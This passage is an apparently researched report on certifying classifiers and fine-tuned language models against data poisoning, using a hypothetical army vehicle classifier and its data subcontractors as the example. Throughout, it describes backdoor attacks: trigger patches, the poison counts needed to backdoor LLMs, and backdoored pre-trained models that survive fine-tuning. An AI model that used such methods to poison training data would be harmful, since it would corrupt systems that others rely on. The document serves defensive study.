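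A median radius for the whole test set would not show this. If launchers made up 0.1% of the test photographs, the classifier could have a median radius of 9 and no valid certificate for any launcher. The army would have to ask for the certified accuracy for each type of vehicle, measured on enough test photographs to make each figure meaningful.

Wang and colleagues state the conjecture for individual inputs partly because some inputs are much harder to classify than others. On MNIST, a 1 is usually easier to recognize than a 6, 8 or 9, which look more alike, so the researchers don't expect these digits to be equally vulnerable to poisoning.

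### Learning more from each sample

If the conjecture is right, certifying more poisoned samples will require learning methods that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a set of rules for varying the training images, such as by rotating them or changing their colors. It let a CIFAR-10 base model reach the same accuracy with half as many images, and a traffic-sign model with a quarter to a third as many.

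They then increased the number of parts until the base models were about as accurate as before. At a given certified accuracy, Deep Partition Aggregation could now withstand attacks roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on the traffic signs. Doubling would raise the median radius of the 50-model ensemble on CIFAR-10 from 9 to about 18, or 0.036% of the data. The improvement required 600 to 1,000 training passes over each part instead of 200.

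Other researchers had derived one of the two rule sets for CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10 itself, so a poisoned image could in principle influence those rules and, through them, every base model. The other set came from ImageNet and worked about as well. A model builder could avoid the problem by taking rules from data that the suspect suppliers never handled. A trusted pre-trained model can reduce the need for data further.

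An apparent counterexample turned out to support the conjecture. The three researchers who proved the bagging guarantee had also proposed a defense that classifies an image by the labels of the most similar training images. In their tests, it withstood far more poisoning than Deep Partition Aggregation, but only at low clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues suspected that its robustness came from comparing images by a fixed description of their edges, which needs no training. When they built Deep Partition Aggregation's base models on the same description, it became about as robust.

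### Attacks larger than the certified radius

Because the proofs assume the worst case, an attack larger than the certified radius can still fail. Ten well-placed changes could in theory overturn the vote of 31 to 12 to 7. An attacker who knows the hash function can aim at particular parts if the function is as simple as a sum of pixel values. Wang and Feizi instead multiply every pixel value by its own random weight before adding them up. If the model builder keeps the weights secret, the attacker cannot choose the parts. His photographs land at random, and some fall in the same part or reach models that already vote for tank. Even if each photograph took over the model it reached, he would need about 17 on average instead of ten. If it took three photographs to take over a model, he would need about 94.

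Wang and Feizi tested real attacks on their ImageNet classifiers. They put a black square in the center of randomly chosen training photographs and changed the labels to a class the attacker chose. They then put the same square on every test photograph and measured how often the classifiers predicted that class. The square was either 16 × 16 pixels, a sixteenth of the image, or a single pixel.

| Trigger | Poisoned photographs | Attack success, one ordinary model | Attack success, 3 base models | Attack success, 16 base models |
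|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 54.20% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 64 | 85.22% | 82.23% | 56.71% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 90.78% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.27% | 97.56% | 97.25% |
| 1 pixel | 384 | 0.52% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 15.45% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 75.04% | 2.13% |

The certificate for 16 base models covers at most four altered photographs, but the attack with the single-pixel trigger almost always failed even when it used 3,843. The classifier is therefore far more robust to that attack than the certificate guarantees.

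With the large square, the margin was much smaller. Eight times the certified maximum, or 32 photographs, fooled the 16 models on more than a fifth of the test images, and 64 photographs fooled them on more than half. Those 32 photographs average two per base model, among about 80,000 clean ones, which makes the proof's assumption that a single photograph can change a vote more plausible. This ensemble was also easy to overturn because its uncorrupted models were so inaccurate that their votes probably scattered over many of the 1,000 classes, and a few corrupted votes for the same class could then win.

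Splitting the data can still help when an attack exceeds the certified radius. If the model builder divides 1,281 poisoned photographs among 16 parts, each part gets about 80, and the poisoned share stays at 0.1%. Each base model would be as vulnerable as the ordinary network if the attack's success depended only on that share, but Wang and Feizi found that attacks become weaker when the training set shrinks and the poisoned share stays the same. They call this poisoning overfitting. A network can memorize 80 photographs with a black pixel without learning that the pixel matters, so it doesn't react to the pixel in new photographs.

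The protection disappears when each part contains enough poisoned photographs for a model to learn the trigger. For the large square, 24 per part were enough, and the 16 models then did hardly better than the ordinary network. The number needed depends on the trigger and the learning method, and the army would know neither the trigger nor how many photographs were poisoned.

Wang and Feizi also cite an earlier benchmark by Baracaldo and colleagues, in which Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation did fairly well against several known attacks, including ones that kept the labels correct. But resistance beyond the certified radius is only an empirical finding. The attackers in Wang and Feizi's tests chose their photographs at random and did not try to exploit how the defense divides the data. Wang and Feizi suggest that future attacks could avoid poisoning overfitting, for instance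 with triggers that a network learns from very few examples.

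## Does starting from a trusted model, or knowing the learner, raise the number?

Both can raise the number a great deal. If the model builder can trust the images, or a pre-trained model (one already trained on other data), each base model needs far fewer suspect samples, so the builder can split the data into more parts. If the builder knows exactly how the training data affects the learner, he can calculate how many poisoned samples it takes to change a base model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. The first approach moves the risk to the trusted images or pre-trained model, and the second has so far worked only for simple models.

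### When the images are clean

SS-DPA, the variant of Deep Partition Aggregation for label flips, assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. Levine and Feizi measured how much this assumption is worth:

| Data | Parts | Median radius, nothing trusted | Clean accuracy | Median radius in label flips, images trusted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 25 | 90.89% |
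| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 124 | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 392 | 89.02% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 25 | 97.09% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 50 | 96.76% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 485 | 95.62% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 645 | 93.90% |

On CIFAR-10, trusting the images raises the best median radius from 9 to 392, or 0.8% of all labels. The radius of 9 also covers nine label flips, so trusting the images makes the guarantee against a dishonest labeling firm more than 40 times larger. The vote with trusted images also loses very little accuracy as the number of parts grows, unlike the vote without them.

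With 50 or 250 parts, the median radius is at or just below its maximum of half the number of parts, which means the base models almost always agree. The gain on handwritten digits is much smaller because a network can learn them from about 20 images anyway.

None of this protects the army from the collection firm, whose photographs shape the features that all the base models share. The model builder could avoid that by taking the features from a model trained on other data and going back to a hash function. The certificate would then cover inserted and deleted photographs again, but the army would have to trust the pre-trained model.

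### Certificates for generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies this approach to language models. Suppose the army wants an assistant that answers mechanics' questions. The model builder starts with a pre-trained language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on questions and answers from the data suppliers. To do this, the builder splits the examples into parts, fine-tunes one copy of the model on each part, and takes a vote among the copies.

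A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The copies vote on each token and add the winner to the text before voting on the next. Each vote is a classification with around 50,000 classes, so the radius from Deep Partition Aggregation applies to it. But that radius assumes that the text so far is the same as it would have been without the attack. If an attacker can change the third token, the certificate for the fourth no longer holds.

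Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. An answer is stable against an attack of a given size if the attack can't change any of the answer's tokens. It is valid if the attack can't produce a harmful output that the defender named in advance.

Suppose the correct answer is "Drain the fuel tank before welding." An attack that changes it to "Before welding, drain the fuel tank" breaks stability but does no harm. An attack that produces "Weld the tank while it is full" could kill someone. A validity certificate allows the first change and rules out the second. But the defender has to list the harmful outputs, and a certificate against one sentence does not cover a different sentence with the same meaning.

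Ghitu and Wicker measure the stability of a sequence of tokens by the smallest radius among them. If the first four tokens have radii of 12, 9, 3 and 10, the four together are stable against three changes. Three changes can't alter the first token, so the vote on the second token follows the same text as before, and the same reasoning applies through the fourth. Only the first two tokens are guaranteed against five changes.

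For validity, the defender feeds the model the beginning of the harmful sentence and calculates how many changes it would take to make the next harmful token win the vote. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest number across the sentence's tokens. This is cautious, because an attacker who wants the whole sentence has to win every vote.

### Moving votes to a chosen target

Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the smallest number of votes an attacker must move to make a chosen token or action win. The plain radius only measures how close the runner-up is, and the runner-up may be harmless.

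For example, 50 base models vote on which of four actions an assistant takes when a mechanic reports a broken axle. The attacker wants the assistant to cancel existing orders, but no model votes for that.

| Votes moved | Order part | Schedule repair | Request tow | Cancel orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
| 15 | 14 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
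| 16 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 16 |

The attacker does best by taking votes from whichever action is leading. He first takes four from "order part", which brings it level with "schedule repair", and then takes votes from both. After 15 moves, his target is tied for first. If the target loses ties, he needs 16 moves, so the certificate covers 15 insertions or deletions. The stability certificate for the same vote covers only two, because three moved votes would make "schedule repair" the winner.

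The radius formula that Ghitu and Wicker print seems to contain a mistake. It gives the number of votes the target ends up with instead of the number moved to it, and the two are equal only if the target starts with none. In the earlier vote of 31 for truck, 12 for tank and 7 for bus, the formula gives 19 when bus is the target. Moving 12 votes from truck to bus is enough, because that produces a 19–19 tie, which bus wins. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the validity results below are too high.

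### Choosing the right tool

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained models to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples involving 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on each part. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

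The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the training data, out of a maximum of 250. The radius is the size of the smallest attack that might succeed, so the median certificate covers 248 inserted or deleted examples, or 124 altered ones. The paper treats all other valid tool calls as harmful, so validity here is almost the same as stability.

The combined vote chose the right tool for 67% of test requests, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker give no figure for a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown. The median radius also includes requests for which the vote chose the wrong tool. Half of the requests had a radius of at least 249 and 67% had the right answer, so at least 17% had both. The true share is probably much larger, since models tend to agree more often when they are right.

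The radius is large because nearly all of the 500 language models gave the same answer. Each was fine-tuned on only 100 examples, but unlike the base models for CIFAR-10, they all started from a model that could already interpret the requests and often pick the right tool.

Running the 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker point out that running the models in parallel would bring the time back down to 0.3 seconds, but that would require more hardware than a vehicle or a forward workshop is likely to have. They also tried training only the last three of the model's 16 layers, so that all 500 copies could share the computation for the first 13. This was up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

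For longer answers, the models can't generate the next token until the vote on the current one is finished. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let each model generate a short phrase and take the vote on whole phrases. This requires fewer rounds of voting, but long phrases split the votes among slightly different wordings, which shrinks the radius. In tests with five-token phrases, later phrases had larger radii than earlier ones because the models tended to fall back on stock refusals, which are easy to keep unchanged but of little use to a mechanic.

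### Training on human preferences

The second set of experiments covers preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of such pairs from the AI company Anthropic into 20 parts and tested three language models with one to four billion parameters. With 20 parts, a stability certificate can cover at most ten changes. The table shows the share of prompts for which the first token had a certificate. The harmful target was the first token of the response that people had marked as the more harmful of the two.

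| Model | Token unchanged, attack size 1 | Token unchanged, attack size 9 | Unchanged with run-off, attack size 9 | Harmful token ruled out, attack size 5 | Harmful token ruled out, attack size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.64% | 45.54% | 62.01% | 99.10% | 54.78% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.30% | 9.60% | 42.41% | 98.50% | 26.19% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.81% | 22.54% | 53.86% | 95.59% | 38.61% |

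The first token matters because many attacks on a model's safety training work by changing the opening from "Sorry" to "Sure". But a certificate for the opening doesn't cover the whole answer. At an attack size of one (a single changed training sample), the plain vote guaranteed about the first six tokens on average, and the run-off method about eight. At an attack size of nine, the average was around one token or less. Ruling out a harmful response is easier. The plain validity certificate held for 20 to 25 tokens of the harmful text at an attack size of one, and eight or nine tokens at an attack size of nine.

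Ghitu and Wicker also calculated a collective certificate, which bounds how much one attack can affect 100 prompts at once. They see it as a model of a conversation in which a suspicious user asks "Are you sure?" and the attacker has to succeed again. The method ruled out at least 92% of harmful first tokens, even at an attack size of nine. That figure needs checking because the optimization problem, as printed, lets the attacker exploit only base models that already vote for his target. According to the accompanying proof, he has nothing to gain from those models. If they ran the printed version, the collective results for validity are far too optimistic.

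They conclude that fine-tuning on worked examples is much more secure than preference training. But the two experiments also differ in the task, the models and the number of parts, so the training method may not be the cause of the gap between 249 and nine.

A separate test used a known backdoor method, poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that the model would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" Success was measured by the increase in how often the subject came up, which ranged from 1% to 49% for a single model trained on all the data. For the 20-model vote, the increase was never higher than 6%, and it was lower than the single model's in all 24 comparisons.

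This attack was far too large for any certificate to cover, since every part must have contained many poisoned pairs, so the result is evidence about one attack only. Part of the drop may also simply come from shorter training. Each of the 20 models took 250 training steps, while the single model took 5,000, and a model trained for fewer steps may learn less of everything, including the backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker could have tested this by running the attack on a single model trained for 250 steps.

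### If the pre-trained model is poisoned

All of Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. They treat the pre-trained model as fixed, and every base model starts as a copy of it.

Suppose the army's model builder downloads a language model that someone has backdoored to cancel orders whenever a request contains a certain part number. He fine-tunes 500 copies on clean examples. If the backdoor survives, all 500 copies vote to cancel when that part number appears, so the certified radius is the largest possible. The proof is correct, because no small change to the fine-tuning data would have altered the output, but the agreement that makes the radius so large comes from the backdoor.

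Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that attackers can poison pre-training data or write a backdoor directly into a model's weights. The second method barely affects the model's ordinary performance, they note, so the army couldn't count on finding the backdoor in acceptance tests. In their experiments, they poison only the fine-tuning data and don't test whether an older backdoor would survive.

A backdoor in the supplied model could survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a model through examples, and honest examples would rarely contain the trigger, so they don't directly push the model to unlearn its reaction. The methods that make it practical to train 500 copies also change very little of the model. LoRA keeps all the original weights and adds a small correction, and the version that needs less computation leaves the first 13 layers exactly as the supplier delivered them. These are arguments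 rather than measurements. Survival probably depends on the trigger and on how long the fine-tuning lasts, and a certificate can't show whether the backdoor survived.

In principle, the model builder could extend the guarantee to pre-training by splitting that data too and training every base model from scratch. Each part would need enough text to produce a competent language model, and the builder would have to pay for pre-training many times. In practice, the army can choose between a small certificate that covers all the data the classifier learned from and a much larger one that depends on the starting model being trustworthy.

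### How many flips it takes to change one vote

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that one poisoned sample can take over a base model, which is usually far too pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of photographs. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation. Like SS-DPA, the method covers only label flips and requires trusted images.

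The method, EnsembleCert, first works out how many labels an attacker would have to flip in each base model's part of the training data to make that model vote for each of the other classes. It then finds the smallest combination of flips that changes the winner.

Suppose the army's model builder uses only ten parts, and seven base models vote for truck and three for tank. Truck leads by four votes and wins ties, so an attacker who wants tank to win has to close a gap of five. Changing a truck vote to tank closes the gap by two, and changing one to bus closes it by one. If the three models easiest to turn to tank need 15, 20 and 25 label flips, the attacker could turn all three with 60. But if the third would switch to bus after only 18 flips, 53 are enough. Provided that no other combination takes fewer, the certificate covers 52 label flips, while the older method would certify two.

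Trying every combination would take far too long for a large ensemble. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that the task is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about packing items of different weights and values, and that a computer can solve it in time that grows only with the square of the number of parts.

The harder step is finding how many label flips one base model can withstand. Nobody knows how to compute this exactly for an ordinary neural network at a useful scale. But when a network's layers are extremely wide, its training behaves like a much simpler method that compares new inputs with the training samples. If the builder also applies strong regularization, a penalty that stops the network from following individual samples too closely, the prediction becomes a weighted vote of the training labels. Each photograph's weight depends only on the images, so flipping labels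 doesn't change it.

The worst attack is then easy to find. Suppose three training photographs push the prediction toward truck with strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and two push it toward tank with strengths of 1 each. The total is 10 in favor of truck. Flipping a label reverses that photograph's push, so flipping the strongest one reduces the total to zero. Flipping the next strongest brings it to −8 and changes the output to tank, so the attacker needs at least two flips.

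### Ten parts instead of 1,000

On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips with ten parts. This is 26.5% more than the older method, which needed 1,000 parts to certify 173 with the same strongly regularized learner and can certify at most five with ten parts. On handwritten digits, EnsembleCert certified 356 flips with 12 parts but only 82 with 1,200, where each part is so small that a single flip often changes a vote.

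Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees don't require splitting the training data into many parts. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, some of a single model's predictions were still certified at 1,000 flipped labels (2% of the total), while SS-DPA with 1,000 parts can't certify any prediction beyond 500.

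Even so, 219 is well below the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi certified on the same dataset with a different learner, and 356 is below their 645 on digits. The new medians are also slightly inflated, because they cover only images that the classifier gets right, while Levine and Feizi took theirs over all test images. EnsembleCert's advantage also depends on regularization. When regularization was weak, a few flips could change a base model's vote, and the new certificates were hardly larger than the old ones.

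The certificates are exact only for networks of infinite width. For a real network they are approximate, and the error shrinks as the layers get wider, but the published certificates don't correct for it. The networks were also very simple. For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used one hidden layer without the nonlinear step that gives neural networks most of their power, and relied on features that Levine and Feizi had already learned from the images. Most of the classifier's information about photographs is in those features, which the certificate assumes are trustworthy.

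Within these limits, the method can handle training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. Certifying one CIFAR-10 prediction took from about five seconds with 50 parts to almost two minutes with 500. LabelCert, an earlier exact method based on the same theory, was practical only for a few hundred training samples.

### Bounding the trained parameters

Abstract Gradient Training works with ordinary networks of finite width and doesn't need an ensemble. Sosnin and colleagues follow the training procedure step by step and calculate a range for every parameter, wide enough to include every model that any allowed tampering could produce. If all the models within the final ranges label a photograph "truck", that label is certified.

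Suppose a training step uses a batch of ten photographs, and the model builder limits each photograph's pull on a parameter to between −1 and 1. An attacker who replaces one photograph can change its pull by at most 2, and the batch's average pull by at most 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker can then shift the parameter by at most 0.02. If honest training would have set it to 1.95, it must lie between 1.93 and 1.97.

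In the next training step, the effect of the unpoisoned photographs is also uncertain, because it depends on parameters now known only as ranges. The ranges therefore widen with every step, even when the real effect of the poisoning would have faded. Eventually they can include so many models that no photograph gets the same answer from all of them.

The model builder needs to calculate the ranges only once and can then use them for any number of test photographs. The ranges cover an attacker who adds or removes samples, makes limited changes to them, or replaces them completely. This kind of calculation could also show whether one planted photograph can change a base model's vote, and Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

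Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried such a combination for label flips, using an earlier version of the method to certify the base models. It certified considerably more than SS-DPA on CIFAR-10 when the data was split into a few parts. But the base models were linear classifiers on ready-made features, and the calculation was too slow for larger ensembles. They also report that the ranges can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. According to their paper, researchers had tested the earlier version only on small multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. A modern vehicle classifier is far larger and trains for many thousands of steps.

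### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the widening ranges by describing the entire training run as one optimization problem. The unknowns include which samples the attacker changes, what he changes them to, and the value of every parameter after every step. A solver then searches for the attack that does the most damage to the finished model. If the solver finishes, the answer is exact, meaning it has either found an attack of the given size that changes the output or proved that none exists.

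A small certified radius then means that the model really is fragile. But the problem grows very quickly, because the solver needs a separate yes-or-no variable for whether each hidden neuron is on for each photograph in each training step. A network with 100 hidden neurons that trains for 1,000 steps on batches of 50 photographs would need five million of these variables. The problem also contains products of unknown parameters and unknown pixel values, which make it even harder to solve. The researchers claim exact certification only for "small, linear models", and present the method as a proof of concept that can show where faster methods are too pessimistic.

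It also assumes that each poisoned sample replaces an honest one and that the training order stays the same. It therefore covers replaced photographs and flipped labels, but not a collection firm that adds photographs to the delivery and shifts the later ones into different batches. Both this method and Abstract Gradient Training require fixed initial parameters and a fixed data order, so the army would need the model builder's complete training recipe, including the random seed, to compute either certificate.

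## What do the guarantees mean when subcontractors curate the data?

Armed forces already rely on contractors and their subcontractors to prepare training data. One example is Sequoia, a contract for labeling images and other data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). When NGA (2024) invited bids, it set a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years and called Sequoia its largest data-labeling effort to date. Among other things, the labels support NGA's Maven program, whose computer vision models detect, classify and track objects in images from intelligence sensors.

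NGA gave the whole contract to one company, a Virginia startup called Enabled Intelligence. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) dates the award to September 2025. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* lists the company's partners as BAE Systems, Vantor, Whiteboard Federal "and others", so an outsider can't tell how many firms will handle the images. NGA may know more. Procurement law governs how much a contractor has to disclose about its lower-tier subcontractors.

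The early labelers for Maven, which began as a Pentagon project to sort drone video, were much further from the buyer. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw satellite images in October 2017 to CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), a company that passed such work to online gig workers. An account executive there confirmed that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, but The Intercept doesn't report which of them labeled the Maven images.

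Ordinary data security does little against a dishonest labeler, who needs access to the data to do the job. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* argues more generally that neither access controls nor encryption would adequately stop poisoning. It recommends that organizations "know their supplier", which is harder when the supplier uses subcontractors.

### How many poisoned samples an attack needs

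The best-known estimate of how many poisoned samples an attacker needs is 250. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens.

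Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though additional clean data reduced their share to only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

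ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet promoting a defense conference, goes beyond the evidence when it says that 250 documents can backdoor a language model "of any size". The study tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and its pre-training experiments covered only two simple behaviors, writing gibberish and switching from English to German. It also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

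*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, tested an attack that would be more useful to an adversary, in which the finished model runs a malicious command on the user's computer. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. These were single training runs, but they suggest that complicated behaviors need many more poisoned documents than gibberish does.

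Counts for fine-tuning vary just as widely:

- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor from 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.
- *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.
- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained models to steal passwords and found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data.

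*ToxScreen* (2026) adds that success depends on the target behavior and the model in ways that are hard to predict. Its misclassification backdoors worked almost every time in models of 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in a Llama model with 8 billion.

For image classifiers, the smallest counts are about as low. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed 18 poisoned handwritten digits, or 0.3% of a very unbalanced training set, for an attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time. Wang and Feizi used 32 photographs with a large black square, among 1.28 million, to fool an ordinary network on 70% of test images. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) also found that a backdoor in handwritten digits required a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how much clean data the researchers added.

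Other image studies report shares of the data instead of counts. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for an object detector was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the attack reached full strength when about 0.9% of the training images were poisoned. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers that worked badly at 1% in a model that handles both pictures and text became reliable at about 5%. In the army's set of 50,000 photographs, 0.9% would be 450 images and 5% would be 2,500.

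All of these counts are higher than nine, the median certified radius for 50 base models on CIFAR-10. But they are for a single model trained on all the data, and splitting the data makes the attack harder. If it took 18 poisoned photographs to backdoor each base model, an attacker whose photographs were assigned at random would need about 900 to put 18 in each of the 50 parts. The finding that clean data doesn't dilute poison therefore partly favors partition aggregation, because backdooring a model trained on a smaller part doesn't take proportionally fewer poisoned samples. However, no proof supports the figure of 900, and a better trigger could reduce it.

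Certificates for fine-tuned language models compare better with the size of the attacks. For the task of choosing software tools, Ghitu and Wicker's median certificate covered 248 inserted or deleted examples, several times the 15 to 50 that were enough for an attack to succeed in two of the fine-tuning studies. The certificate is still valid only if the pre-trained model is trustworthy.

### A supplier with 4,000 photographs

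Suppose one subcontractor supplies 8% of the army's 50,000 photographs, or 4,000, and the typical certificate covers nine poisoned photographs. Ten poisoned photographs, or one in every 400 that the subcontractor delivers, would exceed that limit. The hash function spreads the photographs evenly across the 50 base models, so if the subcontractor poisons its whole delivery, each model trains on about 80 poisoned photographs.

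The model builder can't solve this by making more parts, because each base model would have too few photographs to learn from. To certify any output against 4,000 added photographs, he would need at least 8,000 base models, each trained on about six photographs. If the subcontractor instead replaced 4,000 honest photographs with poisoned ones, each replacement would count as two changes, and he would need 16,000 base models with about three photographs each.

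If NGA supplies the satellite and aerial images, a labeling contractor might control only the labels. Guarantees are stronger when the images can be trusted, but still too weak to cover everything one contractor could change. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's best median certificate against label changes alone covered 392 flips among 50,000 labels. A firm that labels 8% of the images could flip 4,000, about ten times as many.

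A certificate stated as a number of poisoned samples suits attackers with limited access, such as an outsider who slips a few photographs into a source that an honest supplier uses, or an employee who can tamper with a handful before someone notices. A supplier, however, could tamper with all the data it is contracted to provide.

If the army suspects one supplier, it doesn't need a certificate. The model builder can retrain without that supplier's 4,000 photographs and see which outputs change, although this comparison would miss a backdoor unless someone tested a photograph with the trigger. The problem is harder when any of the suppliers could be dishonest.

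### Counting suppliers instead of photographs

Research on federated learning has already changed the unit that certificates count. In this setting, many participants, called clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts malicious clients instead of poisoned samples, because certificates counted in samples fail when a single malicious client can poison as many of its own samples as it likes.

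In their method, a server hashes each client's user ID to place the client in one of N groups. It trains one model per group and combines the models' predictions by vote. A malicious client can affect only its own group's model, so it can change at most one vote, whatever it does to its data. It can't switch groups because its ID is fixed when it registers.

Cao and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training digits evenly among 1,000 clients and the clients among 500 groups. They certified 81% of the test digits against 100 malicious clients, who would hold about 6,000 digits, or 10% of the training data. Deep Partition Aggregation's best median certificate on MNIST covered 509 samples. Cao's method can cover many more because it assumes that all the poison comes from at most 100 clients. If an attacker planted 6,000 digits across all 1,000 clients, the certificate would not apply.

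In the army's case, each supplier corresponds to a client. Suppose 12 suppliers deliver about 4,000 photographs each, and the model builder trains one base model on each delivery. On one photograph, nine models vote for truck and three for tank.

| Corrupt suppliers whose models switch to tank | Truck | Tank | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | truck |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | truck |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | depends on the tie rule |
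| 4 | 5 | 7 | tank |

The vote-counting proof is the same as for partition aggregation. The output stays the same with two corrupt suppliers however the model builder breaks ties, and with three if ties go to "truck". Two suppliers together control about 8,000 photographs. They can add, delete, alter or mislabel as many as they like, and no change counts twice, because everything a supplier delivers stays in that supplier's part.

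This certificate still covers one input at a time, so an image of a striped tank needs its own certificate. But if two corrupt suppliers train their models to classify striped tanks as buses, the backdoor gets only two of the 12 votes, because the other ten models were trained without the poisoned data.

The base models must stay as isolated from one another as they are in partition aggregation. The builder also needs a reliable record of which supplier delivered each photograph, since anyone who can file photographs under another supplier's name can affect a second base model's vote.

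Changing the unit creates a new weakness. If all 12 suppliers collect photographs from the same public website, an outsider who posts a few poisoned photographs there can affect all 12 models. To guard against both corrupt suppliers and outsiders, the builder could use a hash function to split each delivery into four parts, then train 48 base models on about 1,000 photographs each. A corrupt supplier can then change up to four votes, and a planted photograph can change one vote for each delivery it gets into. The winner of a 36-to-12 vote stays the same if up to 11 votes change, which allows for two corrupt suppliers plus three photographs each planted in a single delivery, or 11 such photographs if all the suppliers are honest.

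### Suppliers who specialize or share a labeler

Cao and colleagues' best-known result uses clients with equal amounts of data. Real suppliers are more likely to specialize. If one supplies only images of tanks, a base model trained on that data will probably label everything a tank. With 12 specialists, the vote would mostly reflect how many suppliers work on each type of vehicle. A supplier that photographs only in the desert and another that photographs only in snow would create a milder version of the problem, because each one's model may do badly on the other's terrain.

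The builder can group suppliers so that each base model trains on every type of vehicle. If each model needs one tank supplier, one truck supplier and one bus supplier, 12 suppliers are enough for only four models. A unanimous vote of four survives one corrupt supplier, but two corrupt suppliers in different groups can produce a 2–2 tie.

Alternatively, he can let the groups overlap. Another version of Cao and colleagues' method puts a random set of clients in each group, and when the clients are only a few dozen organizations, a server can train a model for every possible small group. The table shows what this would mean for the army, assuming all the models agree before any attack.

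| Suppliers per model | Base models | Photographs per model | Corrupt suppliers that a unanimous vote survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | about 4,200 | 5 |
| 2 | 66 | about 8,300 | 3 |
| 3 | 220 | about 12,500 | 2 |

Larger groups give each model more photographs and more variety, but they put each corrupt supplier in more groups. With three suppliers per model, each supplier is in 55 of the 220 groups.

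Neither arrangement helps much with rare vehicles. If only two of the 12 suppliers have photographs of mobile missile launchers, only two of the single-supplier models can recognize one. The other ten will vote for something else, so the ensemble will usually be wrong about launchers even without an attack.

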